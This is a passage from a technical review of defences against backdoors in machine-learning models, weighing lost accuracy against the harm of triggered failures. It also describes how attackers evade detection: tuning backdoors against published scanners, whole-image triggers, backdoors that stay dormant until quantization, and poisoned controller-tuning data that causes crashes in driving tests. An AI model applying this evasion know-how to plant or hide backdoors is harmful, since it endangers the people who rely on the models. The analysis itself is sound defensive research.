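Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't train its twin, because that requires the original data and settings. Xu and colleagues suggest using another clean model of the same design, trained in the same way. Estimates from this substitute were off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The error was 1.6 to 6.8 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and Anti-Backdoor Learning, because their results vary a lot from one run to the next. Developers would need to average over several clean models before trusting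 an estimate for these four defences.

### The unfinished training schedule in BackdoorBench

The twins also exposed a fault in the benchmark. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the weights and finishes with small ones, which give the model its last few points of accuracy. For three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench's settings reduce the size of the adjustments after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes through the data. But the benchmark stops after 100 passes, so none of these reductions takes effect. The attacks' developers had scheduled the reductions for runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and the benchmark shortened the runs without rescheduling them.

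The resulting models are undertrained. Many defences include retraining, which supplies some of the training the model missed and so raises its accuracy. In a table of results, the defence then appears to remove a backdoor and improve the model at the same time.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the schedules and changing nothing else. With the faulty schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 1.84 points on average. With a complete schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. The BadNets twins, which normally get the complete schedule, lost 0.50 points with it and gained 2.08 points with the faulty one. In all 44 repeated runs, accuracy rose with the faulty schedule and fell with the complete one. Backdoor removal can't explain the gains, since the twins had no working backdoor.

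The benchmark's defence effectiveness rate hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claim of no lost accuracy depends on the undertrained models. One of these papers reports that its defence, CGD, improves accuracy by 3.4% on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD's code on twin models that had never been poisoned, it raised accuracy by 2.43 points in those trained on the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points in those trained on the complete one.

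The fault has little effect on rankings of defences against a single attack, since every defence starts from the same model. It matters when someone takes a rise in accuracy after a defence as evidence that removing a backdoor does not reduce accuracy, or averages accuracy losses over several attacks. A developer who receives an undertrained model will gain accuracy by retraining it, but would gain just as much if backdoors were not a concern.

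### Larger losses in other studies

Two other groups have measured how much accuracy clean models lose when a defence is applied. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, ran several defences on unpoisoned models to check their own method, TSC. They gave each defence 5% of the training data. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and ImageNet100 (larger photographs in 100 classes).

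| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German signs | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the defence | 93.12% | 99.20% | 84.32% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.02 | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| FT-SAM | 1.80 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| TSC | 2.00 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| SAU | 3.15 | 2.36 | 7.39 |
| I-BAU | 5.65 | 3.80 | 7.22 |
| ANP | 10.03 | 3.77 | 6.54 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-10 column closely matches the twins for fine-pruning, SAU and I-BAU. ANP loses more accuracy here, though the twins suggest that the loss depends heavily on how the defender chooses the threshold. Losses are smaller on traffic signs, but accuracy starts out very high there. I-BAU raises the error rate from 0.8% to 4.6%, nearly six times as many mistakes.

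*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) reports far larger losses. NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by an average of 20 to 31 points, and one model fell below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The twins had lost only a third of a point under NAD.

The amount of clean data can't explain why I-BAU reduced accuracy by under 6 points in one study and at least 20 in the other, although it greatly changed how much accuracy was lost to fine-pruning. Arazzi and Nocera gave every method 5% of the training data, the same share as Peng and colleagues.

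A more likely reason is that only some of the methods had a safeguard to stop a repair that was going badly. Arazzi and Nocera describe one that discards any version of the model whose accuracy has fallen more than 5 points from its starting value. In their appendix, they list three methods that used it: their own, fine-pruning and ANP. They do not list NAD or I-BAU, and neither could have lost 20 points with the safeguard in place. If those two ran without it, part of the contrast between the methods comes from the safeguard and not from the repairs.

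A single collapse in accuracy can also distort an average over a few models. Arazzi and Nocera could run NAD and I-BAU on only two of their four network designs, at least for the backdoored models, so their averages for clean models may cover only a few runs. Peng and colleagues appear to give a single run for each clean dataset, which might have missed the bad cases. In their tests on backdoored traffic-sign models, I-BAU usually kept accuracy above 90%, but twice left it below 15%.

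I-BAU probably lowers the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 model by around 6 points typically, with some risk of a much larger loss. Developers can guard against the larger loss by measuring clean accuracy after any repair and going back to the original model if it has fallen too far, but they then keep any backdoor the original contained.

### Scanning before repairing

In the table above, no model lost accuracy under Neural Cleanse because it scans for a backdoor before repairing anything. It correctly found no backdoor in any of the three clean models, so it did not change them. This suggests scanning every model and repairing only those that the scan flags.

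The accuracy saved depends on how often the scan raises a false alarm. Neural Cleanse did much worse on the twins of Xu and colleagues, flagging 13 of 34 even when those with the faulty schedule are excluded, and each unnecessary repair lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Arazzi and Nocera ran their own scanner on 48 clean models and had 12 false alarms. The rate was 42% on datasets with ten classes and 8% on those with more, because the scanner compares two independent lists of suspect classes, which are less likely to overlap by chance when there are more classes. The 12 unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and never by more than 4.7, thanks to the safeguard.

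Suppose a share *p* of models have a backdoor. The scan flags a share *d* of these (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the clean models (the false-alarm rate). If a repair costs *c₀* points on a clean model and *c₁* on a backdoored one, the average accuracy loss is

always repair: (1 − p)c₀ + p·c₁

scan first: (1 − p)f·c₀ + p·d·c₁

Xu and colleagues give the first formula and point out that benchmarks publish only the case where *p* equals 1, which can mislead someone choosing between repairs. In their BadNets results, fine-pruning has a lower reported cost than fine-tuning. When the costs for clean models are included, fine-tuning has the lower cost unless more than about 43% of the models have backdoors.

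We can compare the policies using a hypothetical company with 1,000 downloaded models, 20 of which have a backdoor. The 2% share is invented, because nobody knows the real one. We also assume that a repair lowers any model's accuracy by 3 percentage points and removes a backdoor 90% of the time, and that the scan flags 80% of models with a backdoor and 25% of models without one.

The scan flags 16 of the 20 backdoored models and 245 of the 980 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 16 is genuine.

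| | Always repair | Scan first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models repaired | 1,000 | 261 | 0 |
| Average accuracy loss (points) | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Expected working backdoors left | 2.0 | 5.6 | 20 |

Scanning first avoids about three quarters of the accuracy loss and still removes 14.4 of the 20 backdoors. Repairing everything removes another 3.6, but the company has to repair 739 more models, 735 of which are clean. Removing the last few backdoors therefore loses much more accuracy per backdoor than removing the first ones. A company might still accept that loss if a triggered failure could kill someone, but would be foolish to accept it if the failure could only spoil a photograph.

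Lowering the false-alarm rate to 8% would cut the average loss to about 0.3 points without changing the number of remaining backdoors. The company could also run a second scanner on the flagged models and repair only those that both flag. If the scanners had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, the average loss would fall to 0.22 points, but 8.5 backdoors would remain. Two scanners that look for similar signs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss would fall by less in practice.

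### Backdoors that the scan misses

The 80% detection rate is the least reliable number in the example. Arazzi and Nocera measured how often the classes their method selects for repair included the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, they did for 96% of backdoored models when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training images, but for only 42% when the attacker had poisoned 1%. With 1% poisoned, the method selected about three of the ten classes, and picking three at random would include the target 30% of the time.

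With a detection rate of 42%, scanning first lowers accuracy by 0.76 points on average, almost the same as before, but leaves about 12 working backdoors instead of 5.6. The company wouldn't notice the difference, because nearly all the alarms are false in both cases and so their number hardly changes.

Neural Cleanse has similar gaps. It left attack success above 15% in six of the 16 tests in Peng and colleagues' main set on CIFAR-10, and in eight of 16 on ImageNet100. In four of the six CIFAR-10 failures, accuracy and attack success barely changed, so the scan had presumably found nothing and started no repair. The scan looks for an unusually small patch, and several of the attacks it missed alter the whole picture. A scanner may leave clean models unchanged simply because it rarely flags any model.

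Published scanners come with code, so an attacker can also run them before releasing a model and keep adjusting it until they detect nothing. A detection rate averaged over a researcher's list of attacks will then be too optimistic, because the attacker will use whichever attack works best. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of defence papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

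Narcissus, the attack that leaves training labels correct, is already close to this worst case. Arazzi and Nocera tried four scanners on CIFAR-10 models with a Narcissus backdoor. Two never ranked the attacker's target class first, and the other two, including Arazzi and Nocera's own, did so for one model in four.

They also trained backdoors to evade their own scanner by penalising the signs it detects. They could not produce a backdoor that was both invisible to the scan and impossible to remove. To stay hidden, the trigger had to spread over the whole image, and a short round of retraining on clean images usually removed backdoors with such triggers. One kind lasted longer, with its attack success swinging between 0% and 100% from one pass of retraining to the next.

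This is reassuring for a developer who repairs every model, but much less so for one who scans first, because a backdoored model that passes the scan never gets the retraining that would have erased the backdoor. If attackers can push the detection rate down to the false-alarm rate, scanning first amounts to repairing a random selection of models. If they can push the detection rate to zero, the company in the example loses 0.74 points on average and keeps all 20 backdoors, which is worse than doing nothing.

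One remedy is to give every model a mild repair, such as a brief retraining, and keep the repairs that lose more accuracy for models that the scan flags. Results from the twins suggest that retraining alone lowers a clean model's accuracy only slightly, by about 0.1 to 0.2 points for fully trained CIFAR-10 models. But it left many ordinary backdoors in place, so the developer would get only partial protection, against attacks that are easy to erase.

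### Scanning compressed models

Developers often compress a model before they use it. The most common method, quantization, saves memory and computing time by rounding each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit integer. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences before and after this step. They report that 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate of all five to zero, while the backdoor attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

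The effect was narrower than that summary suggests. Four of the five defences had already failed on the uncompressed models. Only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor before compression and missed it afterwards, on one CIFAR-10 model and one traffic-sign model. Both models had the same network design and the same attack, a small white square in the corner of the image.

The four earlier failures may not mean much either. Pandey and Ye describe running each defence on clean images only. Three of the four (STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering) look for triggered or poisoned examples among the images they process, and a clean set contains none. The fourth, fine-pruning, repairs models rather than detecting backdoors, so Pandey and Ye adapted it to flag models with many idle units.

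Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the uncompressed CIFAR-10 model because the patch that pushed images into the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 over all classes. On the 8-bit model, every class had a patch size of exactly 27.9, so no class stood out. Neural Cleanse finds each patch by repeatedly making small changes that improve it. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights leaves flat regions where no small change is better than another.

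Identical sizes for every class suggest that the search got no useful signal from the compressed model. Rounding may not be the whole reason. Pandey and Ye also simulated much coarser 4-bit compression by rounding the weights while calculating at full precision. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, but it failed on CIFAR-10, where the rounding had cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. The 8-bit failure might therefore have more to do with how the compressed model calculates than with the loss of precision.

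In either case, a developer who has the original model can avoid the problem by scanning before compressing, as Pandey and Ye recommend, but a company that receives only the compressed version can't. A scan of the original would probably miss backdoors built to stay dormant until someone compresses the model. Pandey and Ye cite two such attacks, from 2021 and 2022. A scan of the compressed model might also fail, for the reasons above, so a careful developer would also compare how the two versions behave on ordinary images.

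### Filtering inputs instead of repairing the model

An input filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the accuracy loss from a repair, but it rejects some clean inputs along with the triggered ones.

STRIP disturbs each input by blending it with randomly chosen clean images. Pandey and Ye used 100 blends per input. The filter then measures how uncertain the predictions are, using their entropy:

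H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. H is 3.32 if the model spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes, and 0.14 if it gives 98% to one class and 2% to another. The average entropy is high for an ordinary picture and low for one whose trigger survives the blending, so the filter rejects inputs whose average entropy is below some limit.

The developer sets the entropy limit using clean inputs, which fixes in advance the share of them that the filter will reject. Pandey and Ye set the limit at the 5th percentile of entropy for clean inputs. A filter that rejects inputs below this limit would reject about one clean input in 20. A lower limit rejects fewer clean inputs but lets more triggered ones through.

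Rejecting an input does a different kind of damage from misclassifying it. Suppose a model has 95% clean accuracy and a filter rejects 5% of good inputs, independently of the model's mistakes. Of 10,000 good inputs, the model classifies 9,025 correctly and 475 wrongly, and the filter rejects 500. A repair that lowers accuracy by 3 points would instead give 9,200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. The filter leaves fewer correct answers but also fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice if the system can handle a rejected input sensibly. A photo app can leave a rejected picture unedited, but a moving car still has to respond to a road sign when the filter rejects the image.

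Triggered inputs are also likely to be much rarer than backdoored models. If 100 images in a million carry a trigger, the same filter rejects about 50,000 good images to catch at most 100 bad ones. It keeps rejecting good images for as long as it runs, even if the model has no backdoor. A developer can limit this loss by filtering only the models that a scan has flagged, but then any backdoored model the scan missed runs without a filter.

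Blending also takes a lot of computation, since 100 blends mean about 100 extra model runs per input. Even then, a filter may catch few attacks. In tests on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that another input filter, Scale-Up, often preserved accuracy but left attack success high.

Compression can cause a filter to make more mistakes even when the model's accuracy stays the same. Pandey and Ye point out that rounding the weights may shift the entropy of ordinary predictions. An entropy limit chosen on the original model could then reject more good inputs than the developer intended, or fewer triggered ones. The developer should therefore reset the limit on the version that will be deployed.

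## How the cost of failure sets the acceptable loss of accuracy

A repair lowers accuracy on every input the model later handles, but it helps only with inputs that carry a working trigger. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how common those inputs are and how much more harm a triggered failure does than an ordinary error.

### What severity means

The severity of a failure is the harm it would do if it happened, however unlikely it is. A total brake failure would be severe even in a car whose brakes will probably never fail.

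A single failure is more severe when it harms more people, as when a car hits a group of pedestrians. If the same mistake harms one passenger in each of 40 cars, that counts as 40 failures, each as severe as the harm to one passenger. Also treating them as one very severe failure would count the harm twice.

Failures that someone can undo are usually less severe, but not always. A photo app that permanently deletes a blurred duplicate does almost no harm. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it a month later, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

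Many mistakes do no harm because someone catches them in time. Suppose people catch nine in ten of a model's mistakes, and each one they miss does 100 units of harm. The average mistake then does 10 units of harm, but an attacker who strikes when nobody is checking can do close to 100 every time.

A developer weighing a defence against the lost accuracy needs to know the average harm per mistake, after allowing for the mistakes people catch. The harm ratio is this average for triggered failures divided by that for ordinary errors. Official severity scales mostly sort failures into grades, but calculating the ratio requires actual amounts. These can be in money, injuries or lost time, as long as the unit is the same for both kinds of mistake.

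### The break-even rule

The closest published rule concerns adversarial examples, not backdoors. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, point out that researchers usually test a defence with either all inputs attacked or none. They let the attacked share take any value in between and ask which model classifies more inputs correctly overall. The defended model does better only if

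attacked share > lost accuracy / (lost accuracy + accuracy gained on attacked inputs)

Adversarial training, for example, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. By this rule it is worthwhile only if attackers manipulate more than about 17% of inputs. Samsinger and colleagues think the realistic share could be as low as 1%, so a rational developer might leave the model undefended.

Their rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. They acknowledge that a mistake on a manipulated input might cost more, and leave that case for later work. The version below applies their reasoning to backdoors and adds the harm of each kind of mistake. It is a simple extension, not a published result. The symbols are:

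- *a*, the accuracy loss from the defence, as a fraction
- *s*, the fall in attack success, as a fraction
- *r*, the expected share of inputs with a working trigger, which is the probability that the model has a backdoor times the share of inputs that carry the trigger if it does
- *c*, the average harm of an ordinary error
- *h*, the average harm of a triggered failure

For each input, the defence adds (1 − r) × a × c of harm from ordinary errors and prevents r × s × h of harm from triggered failures. Since r is normally tiny, 1 − r is practically 1, and the defence is worthwhile if

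r × s × h > a × c

or, in terms of the harm ratio,

h/c > a / (r × s)

If the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, the exact version becomes r > a/(a + s). Samsinger and colleagues have the same rule, except that theirs uses the accuracy gained on attacked inputs instead of the fall in attack success.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and one in every 10,000 inputs to a backdoored model contains the trigger. Then r is one in a million. Both figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that a defence lowers attack success by 95 points. On clean CIFAR-10 models, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU lowered it by 5.7 points.

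| | Loss of 0.13 points | Loss of 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors added per million inputs | 1,300 | 57,000 |
| Triggered failures prevented per million inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harm ratio at which the defence breaks even | about 1,400 | 60,000 |

A triggered failure would have to be as bad as about 1,400 ordinary errors to justify the smaller loss of accuracy. The calculation also favours fine-tuning, because it assumes the same fall in attack success for both defences, although fine-tuning left most backdoors other than BadNets in place.

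Rearranging the rule gives the largest acceptable accuracy loss, r × s × h/c. In this example, a harm ratio of 10,000 gives a limit of 0.95 percentage points.

BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate gives a percentage point of attack success the same weight as a percentage point of accuracy, which is right only if r × h/c equals 1. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a triggered failure would have to be a million times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify that weighting.

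A developer choosing between two defences should compare the extra accuracy loss with the extra fall in attack success. The hypothetical company has 1,000 downloaded models, 20 of them backdoored, and triggers are again assumed to appear in one of every 10,000 inputs to a backdoored model. Compared with doing nothing, scanning first loses 0.78 points of accuracy and removes 14.4 backdoors, so it breaks even at a harm ratio of about 5,400. Repairing every model loses another 2.22 points and removes 3.6 more backdoors, so the extra step breaks even at a ratio of about 62,000.

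*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a data collector who discards suspicious incoming values. A rational collector discards values only while the benefit exceeds the accuracy lost by removing genuine ones, and accepts the remaining risk of poisoning.

In the break-even rule, c should be the harm of the errors the defence adds, which may be worse than the model's existing ones. For example, a repair that loses accuracy mainly on stop signs does more harm than one would expect from the overall accuracy figure.

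s × h overstates the benefit if the repaired model still gets triggered inputs wrong in some other way. In the invented stop-sign test from the start, the repair cut attack success by 92 points but raised recovery accuracy by only 54. If reading a stop sign as a warning sign is as dangerous as reading it as a speed limit, the developer should use 0.54 for s instead of 0.92.

### Why severe failures alone do not justify a larger loss

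Suppose an ordinary error in a photo app does 1 cent of harm and a triggered failure does $20, a harm ratio of 2,000. With the figures in the table, fine-tuning and I-BAU each prevent $19 of harm per million inputs, but fine-tuning adds $13 and I-BAU adds $570. The developer should use fine-tuning and reject I-BAU.

If every failure were 1,000 times worse, an ordinary error would do $10 of harm and a triggered failure would do $20,000. Fine-tuning would add $13,000 of harm and prevent $19,000, while I-BAU would add $570,000 and prevent $19,000. The developer should make the same choice as before, because the factor of 1,000 cancels from both sides of the inequality.

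The net benefit of fine-tuning does change, from $6 to $6,000 per million inputs. Saving $6 wouldn't justify an engineer's time, but $6,000 might cover some extra work. The developer could buy more clean images, run several scanners, or repeat a repair and keep the best result. These measures reduce the accuracy loss or remove more of the backdoor. Higher severity is therefore a good reason to spend more money on a defence, even when it doesn't justify giving up more accuracy.

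A common argument overlooks this distinction:

1. Failures in this domain do severe harm.
2. Backdoors cause failures.
3. A more aggressive defence prevents more of these failures but lowers accuracy further.
4. Developers in this domain should therefore give up more accuracy than developers elsewhere.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Lost accuracy means more ordinary errors, and if failures in this domain are severe, many of those errors will be severe too. A car that misreads a clean stop sign because a repair made its model less accurate can kill someone, just as a car with a backdoor can. The argument therefore needs a reason why severe domains have a higher harm ratio or more triggered inputs, and there are four plausible candidates.

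### Timing, fleets and deliberate harm

An attacker can choose the worst moment to trigger an error, whereas ordinary errors happen more or less at random and often do no damage. Suppose one sign-reading error in 1,000 causes a crash, because the road is usually empty or the driver reacts. An attacker who picks a busy junction might cause a crash half the time. The harm ratio is then 0.5/0.001 = 500, however bad the crash is.

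This is a sound reason to treat domains differently, but it has a limit. Even if every triggered failure caused a crash, the ratio in this example would be only 1,000. Timing alone could raise it to 60,000 only if fewer than one ordinary error in 60,000 led to a crash of the same severity. The ratio also depends on how much the harm varies from moment to moment, which is not the same as how bad the worst case is. For example, a badly chosen filter spoils a holiday photo about equally at any time of day, so the attacker gains little by waiting.

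A single trigger can also make a whole fleet fail, since thousands of cars may run the same model. The rule already accounts for most of this harm, because 1,000 cars that fail on the same trigger count as 1,000 triggered inputs. The harm ratio rises only if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread over a year. This could happen if ambulances can't reach every crash or the manufacturer has no time to issue a fix. If failing together triples the harm of each failure, a defence that needed a ratio of 1,400 for isolated failures needs one of only about 460.

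Ordinary errors can also affect the whole fleet, because a repair that makes the model worse at recognising one kind of sign does so in every car. These errors happen at different times, so the manufacturer has a chance to notice them, though perhaps only after someone has been hurt.

Society may also weigh deliberate harm more heavily than accidental harm. A developer can allow for this by multiplying h by a weight. A weight of 10 lowers the break-even ratios in the table to about 140 and 6,000. The choice of weight is a moral judgement. The developer's decision to use the defence causes the additional ordinary errors, whereas an attacker causes the triggered failures, so someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might reasonably object to a large weight and weigh the ordinary errors more heavily instead.

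Giving extra weight to deliberate harm doesn't distinguish dangerous domains either, because the weight applies equally to an attacker who vandalises photographs. It would justify accepting a larger loss of accuracy in cars than in photo apps only if the weight grew with the severity of the harm.

### Attackers who react

The remaining reason is that valuable targets attract more attacks, which would increase r without changing the harm ratio. If triggered inputs are ten times as common, the break-even ratios are a tenth as large.

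However, a more harmful attack is not always more profitable for the attacker. A thief gains from fooling a face-recognition lock, but few people gain from a random car crash, though a terrorist or an extortionist might. Makers of dangerous products may also check their suppliers more carefully, which would make backdoors rarer in their models.

Game theory can describe how attackers respond to a defence. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that detects falsified safety messages between vehicles. The vehicles train it jointly, and an attacker who controls some of them poisons the training so that falsified messages pass as genuine. Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no learned trigger, but the defender faces a similar decision.

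In this game, the attacker chooses whether to attack and the defender chooses whether to defend. A defender who is sure of an attack should defend if defending costs no more than the resulting fall in attack success. The calculation leaves out clean accuracy because it was about the same with and without the defence studied. For a defence like I-BAU, the cost of defending would have to include the lost clean accuracy.

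If attacking is profitable only when there is no defence, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. A defender who always defends deters the attacker and then has no reason to keep paying. The stable solution is for both to act at random with these probabilities:

probability of attack = defender's cost / fall in attack success

probability of defence = (attack success without defence − attacker's cost) / fall in attack success

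Suppose the defence lowers the attack's success rate from 90% to 10%. Defending takes 0.2 from the defender's payoff and attacking takes 0.5 from the attacker's, on a scale where a successful attack is worth 1. The attacker then attacks 25% of the time and the defender defends 50%.

With harm added to these formulas, doubling the harm that a successful attack does to the defender halves the probability of attack in the stable solution to 12.5%, but leaves the probability of defence at 50%. Doubling the attacker's gain from success raises the probability of defence to about 81%. In this game, a target therefore needs more defence when it is worth more to the attacker.

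Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such a balance would last in practice, because a small change by either side upsets it. They also expect attackers' costs to be close to zero, since the law rarely punishes these attacks. A rational attacker would then attack as often as possible, and the number of inputs the attacker can reach would matter most. For a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a road sign, that number depends on how many signs the attacker can visit and how long the stickers stay up.

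Attackers can also adjust to a defence whose settings they know. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a filter that discards training examples far from the centre of their class. A stricter filter removes more poison but also more genuine data, which lowers accuracy. If the attacker knows the cut-off, the best attack is to place poisoned examples just inside it. Ou and Samavi show that a stable solution with one fixed cut-off is very unlikely to exist, and suggest choosing the cut-off at random.

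In a test on a spam filter where the attacker controlled 20% of the training data, choosing at random between cut-offs of 5.8% and 15.7% gave 85.6% accuracy, and choosing among three cut-offs gave 86.1%. The attack in this test lowers overall accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, but the problem with known settings also applies to published backdoor scanners.

Together, these reasons can change the answer considerably. Suppose attackers favour a certain kind of vehicle, so that ten inputs in a million carry a working trigger. Suppose also that good timing gives a harm ratio of 500, and that society counts deliberate harm double. For a defence that cuts attack success by 95 points, the largest acceptable accuracy loss is then 0.00001 × 0.95 × 500 × 2, or 0.95 percentage points. This limit easily allows a loss of 0.13 points, but not one of 5.7.

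### Three rules for an unknown risk

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that the balance between accuracy and resistance to poisoning should depend on how the model is used, and recommends measuring the whole trade-off curve. A developer who has measured the curve still needs a rule for choosing a point on it, and r is usually unknown.

The table below compares three invented repairs with leaving the model alone. The harm ratio is 10,000, and the backdoor, if there is one, always works before the repair. Harm is given per million inputs, and one unit is the harm of an average ordinary error. It includes triggered failures and the errors a repair adds, but not the errors the model made before the repair.

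| Repair | Accuracy loss (points) | Attack success left | Harm if no triggers | Harm if 1 trigger per million | Harm if 100 triggers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 50% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 501,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Aggressive | 6 | 1% | 60,000 | 60,100 | 70,000 |

**Lowest expected harm.** A developer who follows this rule picks the mild repair if there is one trigger per million inputs and the aggressive repair if there are 100. The rule is the best choice when the developer can put believable probabilities on different values of r. The developer doesn't need to know r exactly, because expected harm depends only on the average of its possible values.

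That average can be very different from the typical value. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in 100 million, one in a million or one in 10,000. The average is about 34 in a million, and the highest value accounts for 99% of it. Using the average instead of the middle value lowers the break-even harm ratio from about 1,400 to about 41 for a loss of 0.13 points, and from 60,000 to about 1,800 for a loss of 5.7 points. A developer who used the middle value would therefore badly underestimate the case for a defence.

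Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, handle this kind of uncertainty by simulation. They repeatedly draw likelihoods and impacts from ranges and look at the resulting spread of losses. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the result still depends on the top of the range, where the evidence is usually weakest.

**A ceiling on attack success.** Under this rule, the developer rejects any repair that leaves attack success above a set level, then picks the most accurate of the rest. With a ceiling of 5%, only the aggressive repair qualifies. It adds 60,000 errors per million inputs even if the model never had a backdoor.

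This can still be reasonable if attackers can raise r almost at will, for example by sending as many triggered inputs as they like. It also makes sense if a backup system catches most ordinary errors but would miss triggered failures, because the harm ratio is then very high. The ceiling on attack success needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a defence can meet the ceiling simply by destroying the model.

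With a **ceiling on accuracy loss**, the developer first sets the largest acceptable loss, then removes as much of the backdoor as possible within it. If the ceiling is 2 points, the developer chooses the medium repair. This rule suits a developer who has good evidence about the harm ordinary errors do and reason to think backdoors are rare. It limits the harm from lost accuracy, which the developer is sure to cause, but not the harm from a backdoor that survives the repair.

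The remaining harm can be large. Schneider and colleagues tested four standard defences against a universal backdoor, which can make a model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used about 12,800 clean images and allowed accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. All four defences left attack success at 70% or higher, and the largest reduction was 10 points. If the defence with that reduction had lost the full 2 points of accuracy, it would have needed a harm ratio of 200,000 to break even with one triggered input in a million.

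Allowing a larger accuracy loss made some of the defences more effective, as Schneider and colleagues also found. More clean data had the same effect. Fine-tuning could remove the backdoor within the 2-point limit, but it needed about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. A developer who can check that many images by hand can avoid the trade-off, but most can't.

A developer who can't put probabilities on r might choose the repair with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is the extra harm compared with the best choice in hindsight. In the table, the medium repair's maximum regret is 40,000, at 100 triggers per million, and the aggressive repair's is 60,000, at zero triggers. The mild repair and no repair each have a maximum regret above 400,000. The accuracy ceiling also happens to select the medium repair in this example. If there could be 1,000 triggers per million, the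 aggressive repair would have the lowest maximum regret, so even this approach needs an upper limit on r.

### Attack success is also a guess

The calculations so far have assumed that the fall in attack success, s, is known. But developers usually have no triggered images, as Dunnett and colleagues also assume, so they can't measure s and have to use a value from published tests.

The fall in attack success taken from a paper is more likely to be too high than too low. If the paper reports a fall of 95 points, the true figure can be at most 5 points higher but could be close to zero. At one triggered input in a million, the table's break-even ratios of about 1,400 and 60,000 assume a fall of 95 points. If the defence lowers attack success by only 10 points on the developer's model, the ratios rise to 13,000 and 570,000.

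Testing against weak attacks is one way to overestimate a defence. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a different paper from Lukas and Kerschbaum's, studies attackers who carefully choose which examples to poison in the data used to fine-tune a language model. It warns that many defences have been tested only against attackers who choose examples at random or by simple rules, which can drastically underestimate a model's vulnerability. Choosing the examples more carefully took about 76 hours on a graphics processor for one small benchmark, which a determined attacker could easily manage.

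A developer can get some direct evidence of how well a repair works by planting backdoors in copies of the model, repairing the copies and measuring what remains. The test uses the same network design and clean data as the real repair. But it covers only known backdoors, and a real attacker may have tried the same repair and kept a backdoor that survives it.

This affects the three rules unequally. With enough clean images, a developer can test whether a repaired model meets a ceiling on accuracy loss. For a ceiling on attack success, the developer can show only that the repair worked on other backdoors. The lowest-harm rule requires guessing both r and s, so repeating the calculation with a much lower s is a sensible way to check whether the chosen defence is still worthwhile.

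## Autonomous driving

A self-driving system works in three stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the road. Planning picks a path, and a controller turns the path into throttle, braking and steering. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in all three stages.

### A backdoor triggered by another car

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) attacks the last stage, targeting PID and LQR controllers. These are two standard feedback formulas that keep a car a set distance behind the vehicle ahead or in the middle of its lane. Engineers tune them with recorded driving data. An attacker who alters part of that data can produce a controller that drives normally but overreacts when another car speeds up and slows down in a particular pattern.

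The researchers tested adaptive cruise control in CARLA, a driving simulator, at speeds of 72 to 104 km/h. When the attacking car accelerated and braked hard, the backdoored car hit the vehicle in front every time. Gentler manoeuvres caused crashes in 33% of runs with a PID controller and 78% with an LQR controller. Cars without the backdoor never crashed. In laboratory tests with small robots moving at 1 m/s, the gentlest manoeuvre caused a collision half the time and the two stronger ones always did.

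A 100% success rate measures how often a crash happens but not how severe it is. In the one simulated crash that Burbano and colleagues describe in detail, the car was going about 19 km/h faster than the vehicle it hit. A collision at that speed difference is usually far less dangerous than driving past a stop sign into crossing traffic.

In lane keeping, the backdoor pushed up to 62% of the car's width over the line, compared with 0% for an untampered car. The second figure is 0% partly because the researchers set the disturbance at the level where an untampered car just touches the line.

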